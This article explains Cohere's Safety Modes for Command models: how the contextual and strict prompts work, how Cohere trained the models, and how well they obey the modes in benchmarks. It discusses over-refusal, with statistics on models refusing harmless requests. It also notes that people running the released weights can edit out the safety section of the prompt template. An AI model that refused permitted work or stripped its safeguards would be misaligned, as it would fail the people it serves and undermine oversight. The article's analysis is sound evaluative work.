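# Cohere's Safety Modes: how business customers choose what a language model will refuse

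## What Safety Modes are and why Cohere introduced them

Safety Modes is a setting on the language models that Cohere, a Canadian company, sells to businesses. A language model writes text in response to requests, and its developer trains it to decline some of them. Safety Modes lets business customers influence which requests the model declines. In contextual mode, the default, the model may discuss violence, hate, misinformation and sex but should not provide content that leads to harm. In strict mode, it should refuse to discuss those topics and avoid profanity.

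*Safety Modes*, Cohere's documentation page for the setting, illustrates the difference with one request: "Explain in gory detail how people died of the plague." In contextual mode the model names the bacterium, explains how infected fleas passed it from rodents to people, and describes how the victims suffered. In strict mode the model apologises and declines, on the grounds that gruesome details of people's deaths may cause distress. The contextual answer wouldn't help a reader hurt anyone, but the strict refusal keeps a business's software from producing a kind of text the business doesn't want.

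Some refusals, called the core protections, apply in both modes, and customers cannot adjust them. For example, Cohere says that its models always refuse content that endangers children.

### Cohere, its customers and their users

Cohere is a Toronto company. In October 2026 it was seeking C$7 billion from investors at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *'Frontier fatalism'*). A month earlier it had signed an agreement to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. The deal still needed regulators' approval when Potter (2026) reported it in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*. Cohere's main language models are the Command family, which it markets for work such as summarising, copywriting, extracting information and answering questions.

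The provider makes the model, the deployer builds it into a service, and the user uses that service. If a bank uses a Command model for its help desk, Cohere is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and a customer asking about a lost card is the user. The deployer picks the safety mode, and the user has no part in the choice unless the deployer builds a control for it.

The chain can also include another company between Cohere and the business customer. Oracle, the business software company, passes Cohere's setting on to developers who write scripts for its NetSuite product, as Oracle's *llm.SafetyMode* explains. A developer at a firm that runs NetSuite can therefore choose the mode for that firm's staff. Cohere's *Usage Policy* makes a similar division in its contractual rules, with requirements for everyone who uses Cohere's services and further ones for customers who build applications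 on them.

A deployer steers a model mostly through the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Cohere has long called this the preamble. Cohere's *An Overview of System Messages* ranks the instructions given to Command A. Cohere's own system preamble ranks highest, and the model should follow it even when a user contradicts it. The deployer's message ranks second, above the user's. Command A also has a list of default habits, mostly about tone and formatting, which either the deployer or the user can override.

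The safety mode determines which text governing safety goes in the top layer. A deployer who picks a mode is therefore choosing between passages that Cohere has written, and the chosen passage outranks anything the deployer writes.

### Why one refusal policy fails somebody

When a request touches a sensitive subject, a model may answer when it should refuse, or it may over-refuse. Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, the risk policy it published in 2025, describes over-refusal as the model mistaking a safe prompt for a harmful one. Cohere treats this as a performance problem and sometimes as a harm in itself, giving the example of a model that refuses to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones.

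Much over-refusal happens because a model misreads a harmless request. For example, it may refuse a question about a "strangle", which is an options trading strategy, or about how to eliminate opponents in the video game Call of Duty. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of such errors in four models, reported that Meta's Llama 2 misjudged about 60% of prompts and Cohere's Command R+ about 11%. These models are old, so the figures describe only that period, but they suggest that misreading was a smaller problem for Cohere than for some other developers in the months before it launched Safety Modes.

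A more capable model can fix misreadings, because everyone agrees on the right answer. For example, the options trader should get an explanation of the strangle. Cases are harder when the model understands the request but two customers want opposite responses.

Cohere's framework describes two customers with conflicting needs. One uses the model for educational or journalistic purposes and needs it to describe violent events in history. The other gives the model to a large workforce and wants every employee to stay within prescribed, lower-risk limits, with no profanity, explicit content or violence. If a user of each service asks for an account of the same massacre, a policy based only on the request has to treat them alike. Permitting the account gives the employer text it wanted to exclude, while forbidding it prevents the history service from doing its job. A brief account without details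 would probably leave both customers dissatisfied. Better judgement by the model would not solve the problem, because the right response depends on who has deployed the model and for what purpose, and the request doesn't include that information.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its model of that name, lists the company deploying a model among the parties that the model can harm, along with the end user and society at large. A deployer may therefore have reason to restrict even a description of a massacre, which injures nobody. Similarly, a customer-service assistant that swears at a customer harms the firm commercially, even if the customer only laughs. Strict mode's ban on profanity is hard to explain without this kind of harm.

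Cohere's undated guide *Prompting Command R and R+* contains an example of a single policy. Its prompt templates open with a safety section that overrides the deployer's description of the task. Apart from the sentence giving it that priority, the section consists only of the instruction "Don't answer questions that are harmful or immoral". Whether a request for a graphic account of a massacre counts as immoral therefore depends on the model's interpretation, and both of Cohere's hypothetical customers are bound by it.

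A deployer can forbid more than Cohere does by saying so in its own message, but it cannot permit what Cohere's top layer rules out. The history service therefore needs contextual mode, while the employer could in principle write its own restrictions instead of using strict mode. Cohere's case for offering strict mode rests on convenience and reliability. It had observed that customers often struggle to define what safe use means for them, and it says that it runs evaluations to check that its models adhere to the modes. It could hardly run such checks on every restriction that every customer might write.

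The two modes don't cover every combination of restrictions a customer might want. Cohere's customers include healthcare providers and public services, and it lists the analysis of legal agreements among the uses of its models. An employer in one of those fields might well want to ban profanity but allow frank discussion of injuries or assaults, and neither mode does both. Such a customer has to start from contextual mode and add its own instructions, which brings back the drafting problem that the modes were meant to remove.

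### The argument from context

The idea behind Safety Modes predates the feature. In November 2023, Cohere published *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises*, a guide for business readers by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, the company's head of AI safety, and Maximilian Mozes. Cohere republished it in June 2025. The fourth of the guide's seven themes is that safety has to be tied to a specific context of use.

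Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes argue that "blanket universal standards won't work" because a yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways, and which error is worse depends on what the software is used for. In online content moderation, they argue, wrongly censoring people has proven especially harmful because the errors fall disproportionately on minority speakers and can silence whole communities. In résumé screening, rejecting a qualified candidate does more damage than interviewing an unsuitable one. A developer who reduces one kind of error will often have to accept more of the other.

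Applying this to refusals leads almost directly to the two-customer example. The history service suffers most when the model refuses requests it should answer, and the employer when it answers requests it should refuse. However, the connection between the guide and the product is an inference. Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes were writing mainly about fairness between demographic groups, and they do not propose a setting that customers could switch. Safety Modes has no option for choosing which kind of unfairness to avoid in résumé screening. The general principle carried over, along with the view that the deployer's purpose should help decide which errors matter.

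They also write that instructions such as not to generate anything illegal or unethical are too vague to implement precisely, and that a developer who tries will end up with worse training data. The single line in the old prompt template, with its phrase "harmful or immoral", is an instruction of this sort. A mode that names its subjects (violence, hate, misinformation, sex) gives the people who label training examples clearer guidance, at least in strict mode, where the subject alone determines whether a response is allowed. Contextual mode still requires someone to judge what leads to harm.

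The guide also warns, as its fifth theme, that safety work on the underlying model does not reliably make the finished product safe. It cites research in which developers reduced bias in a model but saw no improvement once it was in use, and it recommends checking each product in its own setting. Safety Modes acts on the model, so if the guide is right, a deployer who selects strict mode still has to find out how its service behaves with its own documents and users.

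### The launch in August 2024

Cohere announced Safety Modes on 30 August 2024 in a blog post, *Introducing Safety Modes*, as a way to give enterprise customers more control over the limits on its models. It released the feature in beta alongside updated versions of two models, Command R and the larger Command R+. In the release notes, *Command models get an August refresh*, the company called it the primary new feature of both models.

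The reasons it gave there closely follow the 2023 guide. Cohere said that what counts as safe depends on the customer's use case and where they deploy the model, and that customers need predictability and control to have confidence in it. It also criticized existing practice, saying that guardrails, the limits on what a model will produce, had "traditionally been reactive and binary". Cohere did not explain the phrase, but "binary" presumably refers to limits that either block a subject or allow it, and "reactive" to limits that a company adds after something has gone wrong.

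Cohere replaced its binary approach with two modes and, at first, a way for customers to opt out. Strict mode is still close to binary, since the model is supposed to refuse any request about violence, whatever its purpose. Nearly all the nuance Cohere advertised is in contextual mode, where the model has to distinguish describing violence from helping someone commit it.

Contextual mode is also a little odd as the default, because Cohere sells to enterprises and its release notes recommended strict mode for "general and enterprise use". The notes recommended contextual mode for entertainment, creative work and education. McKay's *Cohere Unveils Major Updates to Command R Model Series* likewise matched strict mode with corporate environments and customer service. An enterprise that wants the behaviour Cohere recommends for it therefore has to select strict mode. Cohere didn't explain the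 default in the notes. One plausible reason is that a model that refuses too much by default makes a poor first impression on customers who are trying it out.

Cohere also stated in the notes that its models always block core harms. "Always" probably means that no customer can turn the protection off. In its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, updated two months after the launch, Cohere calls its safeguards against harmful text effective but warns that toxic output remains possible, especially over long conversations. It also describes preventing misuse as partly the customer's job. In its later framework, Cohere makes customers who run the models privately responsible for monitoring them, since it cannot see what happens on a customer's own machines.

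Customers could at first decline both modes. They still can on Cohere's older models, but Cohere removed the option with Command R7B, a small model released in late 2024, and has not restored it for newer ones. In April 2025 Oracle added the modes to the Cohere models on its cloud service. Oracle's *Add Safety Modes to Cohere Models in OCI Generative AI* (2025) recommends strict mode for corporate communications and customer service.

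Cohere releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some Command models for research. Once people download a model and run it themselves, Cohere cannot control the preamble or how they use the model. For this situation, *Command A* describes a fixed standard, the core safety behaviour, under which the model should give factual information on sensitive subjects without encouraging or enabling harm. Contextual mode, which enterprise customers get by default, is similar but slightly more permissive because it also allows sexual content.

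## How choosing a mode changes the model's answers

When a developer chooses a safety mode, Cohere's system adds a matching paragraph to the prompt. Cohere has trained the model to follow these paragraphs, so the choice of mode affects which requests the model refuses.

### From the setting to the answer

Software sends requests to a Command model through an API, an interface between programs. Cohere publishes sample code for the plague question in both modes. Both samples name the model and pass on the user's question, and they differ only in the line that sets the safety_mode parameter to STRICT or CONTEXTUAL. If the developer leaves the parameter out, the API uses CONTEXTUAL.

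The API then assembles the full prompt. For Command A, a model released in March 2025, Cohere puts the safety instruction first, before the instructions for default behavior, the deployer's message and the user's question.

The model generates its answer from this whole prompt. Cohere's documentation describes no other effect of the mode, such as switching to a different model or filtering the finished answer. Whether strict mode works therefore depends on how well the model follows one paragraph of that prompt.

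When its prompt includes the contextual paragraph, the model answers the plague question. Cohere prints only the opening of the answer, which cuts off just as the description of the suffering begins, so the example doesn't show how much gore the model will supply.

The strict refusal is a little surprising, because a model that applied the current strict paragraph literally could have answered. The paragraph covers violence, hate, misinformation, sex, profanity and unlawful activities, and death from a disease is none of these. The refusal refers instead to sensitivity and distress, which is closer to Cohere's general description of strict mode as avoiding all sensitive topics. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model has learned a broader idea of strict mode than its prompt describes.

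### The wording of the safety instructions

Cohere publishes an older and a current version of each safety instruction. The current versions apply to Command R7B and Command A. Cohere labels the older ones as applying to models from before the August 2024 updates to Command R and R+. This is puzzling because the safety mode parameter works only from those updates onward, according to documentation from Glitch9, a third-party developer. Oracle gives the same cut-off for its cloud service. The label is probably wrong, and the August 2024 models probably use the older versions.

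| Subject | Older strict | Current strict | Older contextual | Current contextual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse material | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Violence and sex | Avoid describing violent or sexual acts | Refuse anything related | No rule | Allow information and creative writing, short of harm |
| Hate and misinformation | No rule | Refuse anything related | No rule | Allow information and creative writing, short of harm |
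| Profanity | Avoid | Avoid | No rule | No rule |
| Illegal activities | Give no instructions | Give no instructions, including for regulated or controlled activities | Give no instructions | No separate rule |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | State the model's limits and refer the user to a professional | No rule | Same as older strict, but may give relevant information where the context requires it | No rule |
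| Lottery numbers | Refuse | No rule | Refuse | No rule |
| Attempts to override the constraints | Reject | No rule | Reject | No rule |
| Other harmful responses | Decline | No rule | Decline | Refuse anything that could lead to harm, even indirectly |
| Self-harm | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Strict mode's text used to cover descriptions of violent or sexual acts, but it now covers content related to violence or sex "to any amount". Read literally, the current text requires the model to refuse an employee who asks what counts as sexual harassment, which few employers would want. The employee is asking for content related to sex, though not for a description of a sexual act.

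Contextual mode has moved in the other direction. Its older version differed from strict mode mainly by leaving rules out, so permission to discuss violence was only implied. The current version includes an explicit commitment to provide information and creative content on the four named subjects.

Cohere doesn't explain why it dropped the clauses. Losing the rule on lottery numbers probably matters to almost nobody. Losing the rule on professional advice matters more to some deployers. For example, a bank that wants its assistant to refer customers to a financial adviser now has to write that instruction itself. Oracle doesn't seem to have updated its descriptions to reflect this change. It still lists medical, financial and legal information among the things that contextual mode allows, as though strict mode restricted them.

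The clause about attempts to override the constraints may have become redundant, because the safety instruction is now in the top layer of the prompt. When a deployer adds a message, Cohere also inserts a sentence instructing the model to reject anything that conflicts with the system message.

The changes to the rules on harm and illegality are odder. Contextual mode kept a general ban on harmful content but lost its separate ban on instructions for illegal activities, while strict mode kept the second ban and lost the first. For example, distilling spirits at home is illegal in many countries but not especially dangerous to others. The strict text rules out instructions for doing it, while the contextual text rules them out only if the model classifies them as potentially harmful. Cohere still describes contextual mode as rejecting "harmful or illegal suggestions".

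*Command A* lists self-harm as one of five core areas in which Cohere wants to prevent harmful content, along with violence and hate, misinformation, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. Neither current instruction mentions self-harm. In contextual mode, the general ban on harm would cover a request for encouragement to self-harm. Strict mode's wording is weaker on this subject, because nothing in it clearly covers such a request unless the model treats self-harm as a kind of violence. *Command A* describes strict mode as excluding every topic in the core areas, so Cohere evidently relies on training to cover what the instruction omits.

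Cohere seems to have rewritten the text again for Command A+, which it released in May 2026. A user reporting a software fault posted a complete prompt on the model's weights page, which is run by Cohere Labs, the company's research arm. The safety instruction in this prompt is much shorter. The model should answer educational, informative or creative requests "related to safety categories" but should not provide content that is harmful or could be used to cause harm. The prompt doesn't list the categories, so the model has to rely on its training to identify them. The prompt also restores the protection against overrides, stating that these instructions "cannot be overridden by subsequent system or user turns".

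The posted text doesn't mention child sexual abuse material either, although refusing to produce it is the first rule in all four earlier versions. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that Cohere has weakened the core protections, which it describes as built into the models. Developers using the August 2024 models can choose OFF, which leaves out the safety instruction, so the core protections in those models already had to come from training. Cohere gives no full list of core harms, so deployers can't tell from the documentation exactly what the model will refuse in every mode, beyond content that endangers children.

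### Which values work where

The choice of mode also depends on the model and on what the deployer uses it for. The table lists the values Cohere supports on its own API.

| Model | Ordinary chat | With tools or supplied documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command R and R+ (August 2024 versions) | CONTEXTUAL, STRICT, OFF | CONTEXTUAL only |
| Command R7B | CONTEXTUAL, STRICT | CONTEXTUAL only |
| Command A | CONTEXTUAL, STRICT | CONTEXTUAL only |
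| Command A Reasoning | CONTEXTUAL, STRICT, but not optimised when reasoning is on | CONTEXTUAL only |
| Command A+ | CONTEXTUAL, STRICT | CONTEXTUAL only |

The feature's most important limit, shown in the right-hand column, is that the API uses contextual mode if a developer sets STRICT but also supplies documents or tools. Cohere's page doesn't mention an error message, so a developer who hasn't read the compatibility note could easily believe that strict mode is on.

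This makes strict mode unavailable for two of the main business uses of a language model. One is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents supplied with the question, such as a firm's workplace policies. The other is the agent, a model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over several steps, such as a bank's assistant that looks up a customer's card. *Command A* presents the model as optimised for agents and especially strong at RAG, so the mode recommended for enterprise use is unavailable for the work Cohere built the model to do.

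Cohere gives no reason why the modes can't be configured with tools and documents. Strict mode might cause trouble with documents, since a model that refuses anything related to violence couldn't summarise an accident report or an assault claim. Cohere may also not have finished the work, because Glitch9's documentation describes the modes as "not yet configurable" with these features.

RAG and tool use have the same limit, and they also share part of their implementation. Cohere's *Using Command A on Hugging Face*, a guide to running the model from a public model-sharing site, describes supplied documents entering the prompt as the output of a special tool. The sample prompts for documents and for tools both contain the contextual instruction.

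In the same guide, Cohere notes that pasting documents directly into the user's message may work as well as the documents parameter, or better. This may offer a way round the limit for RAG, because a request built that way counts as ordinary chat, so strict mode should still apply. Cohere doesn't recommend the method for this purpose, and it would be somewhat less convenient for the deployer, since Cohere Labs recommends the built-in format to anyone who wants citations. Agents have no equally easy alternative.

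A deployer can also put its own restrictions in its message, but a ban on discussing violence, for example, would conflict with the literal wording of contextual mode. That wording requires the model to provide information on violence and the other subjects, and it outranks the deployer's message. The Command A+ wording is firmer still, because nothing later in the prompt can override it. Cohere presumably intends to let deployers narrow what the model discusses, but it doesn't state this in the text, so a deployer who depends on such a ban should test it.

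Cohere lists Safety Modes among the capabilities of Command A Reasoning, an August 2025 model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Oracle's *Cohere Command A Reasoning* also lists both contextual and strict modes as options for developers. But Cohere warns on its Safety Modes page that the modes are not optimised for this model when reasoning is on, and advises customers to monitor it closely in sensitive contexts. The warning doesn't cover Command A+, a newer model that can also reason.

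Oracle's documentation also conflicts with Cohere's on whether a customer can turn the modes off. Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)* lists a third option for Command A, Off, which applies no safety mode, but Cohere says this option isn't available for the model. The entry may be left over from Command R. But turning the modes off only requires leaving a paragraph out of the prompt, so Oracle's service could actually offer the option.

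The default mode depends on where a developer gets the model. Oracle's cloud service uses contextual mode by default, as Cohere does. For scripts in its NetSuite business software, Oracle makes strict mode the default and offers no Off option.

### How Cohere trained Command A

The modes work only if the model responds differently to two short paragraphs. *Command A* describes how Cohere trained a model to do this. For Command A+, Cohere has published only an outline of similar training stages.

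Cohere began by filtering the data for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns of language from a huge body of text. It removed websites known for child sexual abuse material or sexual content, then used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to remove low-quality material, including more sexual content. This filtering affects every mode because it happens before the model receives a safety instruction.

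Cohere next prepared examples of good and bad answers. Its trained annotators and specialist outside firms labelled some, and automated systems labelled others. To add variety, Cohere had a language model write answers in the voices of people with different identities and beliefs. It also had a model reword answers while keeping their meaning, partly to make refusals follow a consistent policy. Under that policy, the model should refuse unsafe content without apologising, because apologies are a common superficial pattern in training data. The strict answer in Cohere's plague example opens with "I'm sorry", so it may come from a model trained before this policy.

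A model trained on too many refusals learns to refuse too often. Cohere therefore divided the training examples into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, which let the company adjust the balance between them during training. The second set included requests for information on sensitive topics and harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones in vocabulary or structure, as a question about killing a stalled computer program does.

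Cohere used two training methods on these sets:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a good answer and trains it to reproduce that answer.
- Preference tuning gives it a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one. Cohere used a version called Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, so that the model doesn't drift too far from its starting point.

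Cohere found that supervised fine-tuning was more efficient at making the model safe, while preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal. This was true both of models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and of models with 111 billion, the size of Command A.

After a first round of supervised fine-tuning, Cohere therefore ran both methods together and gave them equal weight:

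total loss = IPO loss on helpfulness pairs + fine-tuning loss on safety examples

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss penalises the model for failing to favour helpful answers, and the second for departing from the safe answers in the examples. Cohere used a peak learning rate a hundredth of the earlier one in this round, so the adjustments were much smaller. It also tried two other preference methods. Direct Preference Optimisation performed about as well as IPO, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration gave a worse trade-off between refusing too much and too little.

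The result was a safety expert, one of six specialised versions of the model. The others covered code, mathematics, RAG, multilingual work, and general tasks with long texts. Cohere combined them by merging, which here means taking a weighted average of the experts' parameters:

merged model = w₁ × expert 1 + w₂ × expert 2 + … + w₆ × expert 6

The weights w add up to 1, and Cohere chose them by manual search. Giving the safety expert more weight usually improves safety, but it takes weight from the other experts, and Cohere found the effects of that harder to predict. The final model's refusals therefore depend partly on how much coding or mathematical skill Cohere wanted to keep. Cohere merged the experts once after supervised fine-tuning and again after the preference and reinforcement learning stage. Across the capabilities it tracked, merging lowered performance by an average of 1.8%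 compared with the experts.

The last stage, polishing, repairs damage from merging and brings the model closer to human preferences. Cohere generated four answers to each prompt, scored them with a model trained on human judgements, and fine-tuned on the best. It then alternated between preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new answers and learns from their scores. *Command A* reports that polishing had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. This is unexpected, because the extra data it lists for the preference step covers instruction-following, mathematics and code, with no mention of safety.

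*Command A* is vague about how Cohere trained the model to tell the modes apart. The plague question belongs in the "refuse" set for strict mode and the "answer" set for contextual mode, so the model can learn the difference only if the training examples include the mode. Cohere trained the model to obey system prompts in general by attaching a wide variety of artificial ones to its examples, with instructions such as replying in French or avoiding a certain word. It presumably did something similar with the two safety instructions.

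### Running the model without Cohere's prompt

Cohere trained Command A for two settings. In the first, which *Command A* calls the enterprise setting, Cohere deploys the model for a business customer and the safety instruction controls its behaviour. In the default setting, people run the model entirely outside Cohere, for example from the released weights, and it should fall back on its core safety behaviour.

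Contextual mode is the more permissive of the two modes on sexual content, so deleting its instruction should make Command A more restrictive about sex, at least by design. Oracle's Off option should have the same effect if it works by leaving the instruction out.

The released files include a template that builds the prompt. Cohere explains that this template inserts the contextual instruction unless the developer asks for the strict one. Many people who download the weights will therefore use contextual mode, which permits sexual content, rather than the default setting. Only someone who builds a prompt without the template's safety text gets the core safety behaviour.

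On a discussion page for an earlier set of released weights, jukofyork asked in *The `safety_mode` parameter?* whether the setting worked only through Cohere's API or whether users could control it themselves. Another user, who was trying to disable it, found a safety section at the start of the template. Anyone running the weights can edit that section. Cohere Labs released Command A+ under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so users can do this even in a commercial product. Command A's licence allows only non-commercial use.

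## How well the models obey the two modes

Cohere seems to have published scores for the two modes only once, in the paper *Command A*. They cover fifteen models: Command A, the smaller Command R7B, the August 2024 versions of Command R and R+, and eleven from other developers. All of these models are now old, and Cohere has since released Command A Reasoning and Command A+, so the scores describe the feature's early months.

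### Cohere's test of each mode

For each mode, Cohere put together one set of prompts that the model should always answer and another that it should always refuse. The over-refusal rate is the share of the first set that the model refuses. Safety mode accuracy is the average of the share of the first set that the model answers and the share of the second set that it refuses.

Accuracy is easy to misread, because its practical floor is 50% rather than zero. A model that answered everything would get 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, for an accuracy of 50%. A model that refused everything would get 50% too. Cohere's table doesn't list the share of forbidden requests refused, but it follows from the other two figures. If A is accuracy, O is over-refusal and R is the share of forbidden requests refused, all in per cent, then:

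A = ((100 − O) + R) / 2

R = 2A − 100 + O

For Command A in contextual mode, R = 2 × 75.4 − 100 + 8.3 = 59.1. The table below gives Cohere's figures for seven of the models, with R calculated the same way and rounded.

| Model | Contextual: over-refusal | Contextual: accuracy | Contextual: forbidden requests refused (derived) | Strict: over-refusal | Strict: accuracy | Strict: forbidden requests refused (derived) |
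| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command A | 8.3% | 75.4% | 59% | 10.2% | 87.5% | 85% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 8.9% | 61.8% | 33% | 12.7% | 70.0% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.1% | 82.5% | 75% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 77.8% | 77% | 10.4% | 86.9% | 84% |
| Mistral Large | 8.9% | 70.6% | 50% | 8.7% | 81.1% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.1% | 72.2% | 55% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 58% |
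| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.6% | 60.9% | 25% | 4.0% | 67.9% | 40% |

Command A obeyed strict mode fairly well, refusing about 85% of the forbidden requests. In contextual mode, the default, it refused only about 59%. Contextual mode may be harder to obey because the model has to judge whether an answer could lead to harm, while in strict mode it has to recognise a topic. The gap could also come from the test itself, because Cohere wrote separate prompts for each mode and the contextual ones may have been harder.

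A model can fail to refuse a request without giving a harmful answer. If a user asks for a false story about a vaccine, the model might explain why the story is false. Cohere doesn't say how it scored such responses.

The August 2024 version of Command R+, which Cohere released alongside Safety Modes, did much worse. It refused about 33% of forbidden requests in contextual mode and 53% in strict mode, so a customer who chose strict mode at launch may have got a model that answered nearly half of the requests it should have refused. The test may have been a little unfair, because the older strict instruction had no rule on hate or misinformation, and Cohere doesn't specify which version it used. If it used the newer one, it tested Command R+ on rules that the model's customers weren't using.

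Cohere's own evidence from the time doesn't establish how well the models obey the two modes. The only safety benchmark in its model card for Command R and R+ is BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts. BOLD tests for bias by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology, so a model could do well on it and still ignore the safety mode.

Command A refused forbidden requests more often than Command R+ did, by 27 percentage points in contextual mode and 33 in strict mode. Over-refusal fell slightly in both modes, so Command A didn't improve just by refusing more of everything. Command R7B, which Cohere released between the two, refused about 36% of forbidden requests in contextual mode and only 32% in strict mode. Because the prompts differed between modes, this doesn't prove that strict mode made the model more permissive, but it gives a deployer little reason to rely on strict mode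 with that model.

A more direct test would give the same model the same prompts in both modes and with no safety instruction, but Cohere doesn't report one. Without it, nobody outside Cohere can tell how many of Command A's refusals in strict mode the model would have made without the instruction.

### The claim to the best trade-off

Cohere's main claim from these results is that, in both modes, Command A is on the Pareto frontier between answering and refusing. This means no other model in the comparison does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

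Cohere compares Command A with different rivals in each mode because, it says, each competitor targets different markets and behaviours. The rivals are Mistral Large 2, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B in contextual mode, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in strict mode. Command A has higher contextual accuracy than its three chosen rivals in that mode, but lower than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A buyer would find Cohere's reasoning hard to accept, because they could have used any of these models for an educational service.

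The choice of rivals doesn't affect the claim, because no model in the full table beats Command A on both measures in either mode. But the claim is weak, since DeepSeek V3 is also on the contextual frontier despite refusing only about 37% of forbidden requests. It is there because it rarely refused permitted ones.

In strict mode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the forbidden requests than Command A, which stays on the frontier only because its over-refusal rate was 10.2% and Claude's was 10.4%. Cohere doesn't give the size of its prompt sets, but all fifteen contextual over-refusal rates match a whole number of refusals out of 169, and the strict set seems to be about as large. In a set of that size, one refusal changes the rate by about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two models. Claude had higher accuracy in both modes.

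Cohere gave the other developers' models its safety instructions, as a system message or as the first message of the conversation. As far as is known, none of those developers had trained a model on them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed them better than Command A did, and GPT-4o did about as well in strict mode. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters as Command A, scored 70.7% in contextual mode and 81.0% in strict mode, well above Command R+ and Command R7B.

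This suggests that much of a model's obedience to a mode comes from its general ability to follow instructions and the refusals its developer has already trained into it. Cohere's special training may still have helped Command A, and the improvement over Command R+ is consistent with that. But a customer could apparently have got something like strict mode from another company's model by pasting in Cohere's paragraph.

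### Over-refusal and the choice of prompts

Cohere built its internal over-refusal set by red-teaming the August 2024 Command R+, searching for prompts that made it fail. Cohere warns that this makes the set especially hard for Command A models, which is plausible because a set built around one company's mistakes will miss the mistakes that other companies' models make. Yet without any safety instruction, Command A refused 7.1% of the prompts and Command R+ only 5.3%. Command R+ did better than its successor even though Cohere built the set by attacking it, so the set's construction doesn't fully explain Command A's score.

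Command A compares better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on XSTest, a public benchmark for over-refusal, than on Cohere's internal set. Again with no safety instruction, it refused 1.1% of XSTest prompts, compared with 3.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.8% for Command R+ and 5.6% for GPT-4o. Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 2 each refused less than 1%. Cohere regards XSTest as saturated, meaning most models now do too well on it for the differences to be informative. On the internal set, Claude refused less often than Command A, and GPT-4o refused at the same rate as Command A.

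Cohere mostly used AI models as judges, with human annotations as a check. It reports that the judges identified refusals with very high accuracy and agreement with people, but gives no figure. On the harder task of deciding which of two responses is safer, a jury of AI judges agreed with people 77.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. This moderate result doesn't apply to the mode scores, which depend on the easier task of identifying refusals.

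### The core protections without a safety instruction

Cohere also tested the models without a preamble, to simulate use outside its API. It gave them prompts that might elicit unsafe content in its five core areas, and an AI judge decided whether each response was safe.

| Share of safe responses | Command A | Command R+ (August 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
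| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 87.5% | 45.9% | 98.5% | 33.7% |
| Violence and hate | 89.7% | 47.3% | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| Misinformation | 67.9% | 42.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Sexual content | 63.1% | 5.1% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 61.2% | 21.9% | 90.4% | 69.9% |

The first row covers prompts on child exploitation, which fall under the core protections that Cohere describes as "always operative". Command A responded unsafely to about one in eight of these prompts and Command R+ to more than half, so training alone didn't make either model refuse reliably.

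These figures don't measure how Command A behaves on Cohere's API, where it always receives a safety instruction that also tells it to refuse such material. The instruction probably raises the share of safe responses, but Cohere doesn't publish a figure for the increase. The test is closer to what a customer gets by choosing OFF with the August 2024 Command R+, which removes the instruction, so "always operative" is a much weaker assurance for that customer than it sounds.

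It's also unclear how serious the failures were. Cohere counts a response as unsafe if it supports, encourages or otherwise enables harm, which covers much more than producing abuse material. Oddly, 95.5% of GPT-4o's responses on sexual content were safe, but only 33.7% of those on child exploitation were. Either the second category contains subtle requests that GPT-4o missed, or something went wrong in the scoring.

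Self-harm was Command A's weakest area. The modes may help less with it than with other weak areas, because neither mode's current instruction mentions self-harm. A deployer serving vulnerable people should therefore test requests about self-harm separately.

*Command A* defines absolute safety as the equally weighted average of the five category scores. The reported overall scores for the small models match this average, but those for all nine large models are too low. Command A is reported at 70.4% when its average is 73.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80.0% when its average is 90.7%. Command A ranks third among the large models either way, but Cohere describes it as closely following Claude, and on the category averages it trails by almost 17 points.

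In Cohere's headline comparison for this setting, judges picked the safer of two responses, or the better written one if both were equally safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A, although it gave a higher share of safe responses in all five categories. Cohere attributes such results to Command A engaging with sensitive questions where Claude often gives a non-specific refusal. That engagement matters to many customers, but it doesn't show that Command A was the safer model.

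Cohere also tested safety in nine languages, using the prompts on misinformation and on violence and hate. It reports that Command A was on the frontier between safety and over-refusal in Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean and Arabic. It doesn't break these results down by mode, so a business serving customers in French, for example, has no figure for how well strict mode works in that language.

### Newer models and outside tests

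In its launch announcement, *Command A Reasoning* (2025), Cohere claims that its reasoning model strikes the "strongest balance" between safety and usefulness among its competitors. Cohere bases this claim on internal tests of absolute safety and over-refusal, but the text gives neither the scores nor any results by mode. The missing results by mode matter more for this model than for others because Cohere warns about using the modes when reasoning is on. Cohere's documentation for Command A+ lists Safety Modes as a capability but includes no safety scores. There appear to be no public results by mode for either model.

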